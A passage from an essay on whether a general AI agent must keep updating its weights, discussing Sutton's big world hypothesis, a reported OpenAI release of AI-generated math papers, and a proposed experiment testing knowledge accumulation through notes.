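A bigger notebook would help, but Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a reason to doubt that larger models would outgrow the problem. They study agents that are part of the environment and so face a constraint whatever their capacity. Earlier work imposed a limit on the agent by hand, which they consider arbitrary.

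Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they extend the hypothesis to simulators. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulator, like any agent, is far simpler than the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also says catastrophic forgetting, the main practical objection to constant weight updates, is "totally curable".

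### What has to change

The courier's notebook has to change every week, but the courier can go on reading and writing in the same way. A simple formula for tracking a changing quantity makes the same point:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observation − old estimate)

With α at 0.1, a delivery that takes 20 minutes raises the estimated delivery time from 10 minutes to 11. The estimate changes while the formula stays fixed. A programmer could store the estimate as a weight, or an assistant could write "11 minutes" in a file. The big world hypothesis implies that some part of the system has to change, but not that this part has to be the weights.

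According to lecture slides from McGill University (2026), an agent that sees only the current state of things needs to keep adapting, but ordinary reinforcement learning is enough if the agent can also see which task it faces. A note telling the clerk's assistant which firm it is working for, and what rules that firm follows, moves it towards the situation where it can see its task.

Sutton wants more than this. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes a design he presented that year, in which every component learns continually and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. An agent's concepts are approximations too, and they can turn out to be wrong or too crude. A fixed-weight model can write a correction to one of its beliefs, but it will always interpret the correction with the concepts it had at release. AIXI also has a fixed program, but it avoids this problem only because it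 has unlimited computing power, which an agent in a big world lacks.

The corrections could also pile up. If a model's weights contained a billion facts, 1 per cent of them went out of date each year, and each correction took 20 tokens, the corrections would come to 200 million tokens a year. That would fill 200 context windows of a million tokens each. The model would have to search for the corrections it needed, and it might not detect that a fact in its weights was out of date. Most users would need very few corrections, so this is a weak objection to an office assistant with notes, but it is a stronger one to a single fixed-weight system that is supposed to keep up with everything for decades.

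The hypothesis gives good reason to think that a general agent needs some lasting state it can update. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed would also need to show that a fixed set of concepts can't express the new ones. Whether it can is an open question, which Byrnes also raises about linear algebra.

### 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers of new mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers cover 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

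Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing, which they very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples, and 42 per cent have a complete proof that the program Lean can check step by step. Some papers contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs.

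These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's argument in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). A model that finds hundreds of new proofs has made discoveries, and it didn't need retraining on one problem before it could solve the next. Sutton could reply that such a model's training went well beyond imitation, but that would be a point about how it learned before release.

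Such results are weaker evidence against Byrnes's position, because he expects models to do a great deal with concepts from their training. In one of the most striking, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That sounds like a very skilful combination of known ideas.

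The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that all 372 sets of papers contain clever new ideas. This fits Byrnes's view less well, though a new idea within an established theory is still much less than a new theory.

### From many results to a subject

Solving 372 separate problems doesn't show that a system can build one discovery on another. People had already stated the problems in terms that mathematicians understood, and most of the solutions didn't depend on each other. The model might have done just as well on the last problem without retaining anything from the first 371. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, has the same limitation, because its ten results are spread over fields as different as group theory and lattice cryptography.

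A few of the October results do build on others. One settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation of a certain kind has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but the question for fractions was still open. The model's proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other results from the release. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function.

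So the model's discoveries were useful for making further discoveries, but it is unclear who or what connected them. The model might have found the earlier results in its notes and worked out how to use them, or it might have been working on a single large proof that OpenAI later divided into three papers. People might also have pointed it to the earlier results. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. The zeta result didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

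A proof that relies on two new theorems is a short chain of results compared with linear algebra, which grew over generations. Much of the work in linear algebra went into finding the right definitions, and lists of open problems don't include that kind of task.

Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the release could use them to do many new things. A fixed-weight model would have to come to understand them by reading. At 30,000 tokens a paper, the whole release would be almost 22 million tokens, so the model couldn't fit it all in context and would have to choose what to read, as a mathematician does. If it could use the best of these ideas, develop them for a year and get results that were out of reach without them, that would be good evidence against Byrnes.

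### A test of accumulation

Researchers could run a smaller version of this test with a subject that no model has seen. Mathematicians would invent a set of axioms with interesting consequences and check that it wasn't a familiar theory under new names. A fixed-weight system would then develop the subject for six months, choosing its own definitions and questions, with no restrictions on the notes it keeps. Lean would check its proofs. At the end of each month, the mathematicians would give the system 100 new problems that they had written and kept hidden until then.

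A rising score wouldn't be enough by itself, so the researchers would give the same problems to copies of the system with different notes:

| Notes available in the monthly test | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| All its notes so far | The system's normal performance |
| None, after the same months of work with the notes erased every day | Whether the notes matter, or only the time spent |
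| Notes of equal length on a different invented subject | Whether general advice about research explains the gain |
| Its notes from the first month only | Whether later work added anything |
| The theorems it has proved, without its explanations | Whether it needs more than a list of facts |

Suppose the system solves 35 problems after the first month, 50 after the third and 70 after the sixth, while the copy without notes solves about 20 each time and the copy with only the first month's notes stays at 35. The system would be accumulating knowledge, because the gain from its notes would have grown from 15 problems to 50, mostly due to the later notes. If its score rose to 45 and then stopped, the system would have learned some useful facts about the subject without being able to keep building on them.

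Lean's records would also show how deep the subject had become. A theorem that uses none of the system's earlier theorems has a depth of 1, and any other theorem has a depth one greater than that of the deepest earlier theorem used in its proof. By this measure, the result on Hilbert's tenth problem has a depth of at least 2. A system could inflate its depth with trivial steps, so greater depth means little unless the scores on new problems also rise. If Byrnes is right, progress will stall once the problems depend on several layers of concepts that aren't in the weights.

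Mathematics is an easy case for notes because a proved theorem stays true. In biology or economics, the system would also have to notice when an old note had become wrong, and it could not use Lean to check its conclusions. Success in the test would therefore show that a system with fixed weights can build up a subject, but not that it could do so in every science.

If the system stalled, the researchers could train another copy's weights on the same notes and let it continue. If that copy then solved problems that the fixed one couldn't, with the same notes and computing budget, that would be the best evidence so far that some learning must happen in the weights. If it stalled at the same point, the cause would have to be something else, such as the quality of the notes or of the questions the system chose to ask.
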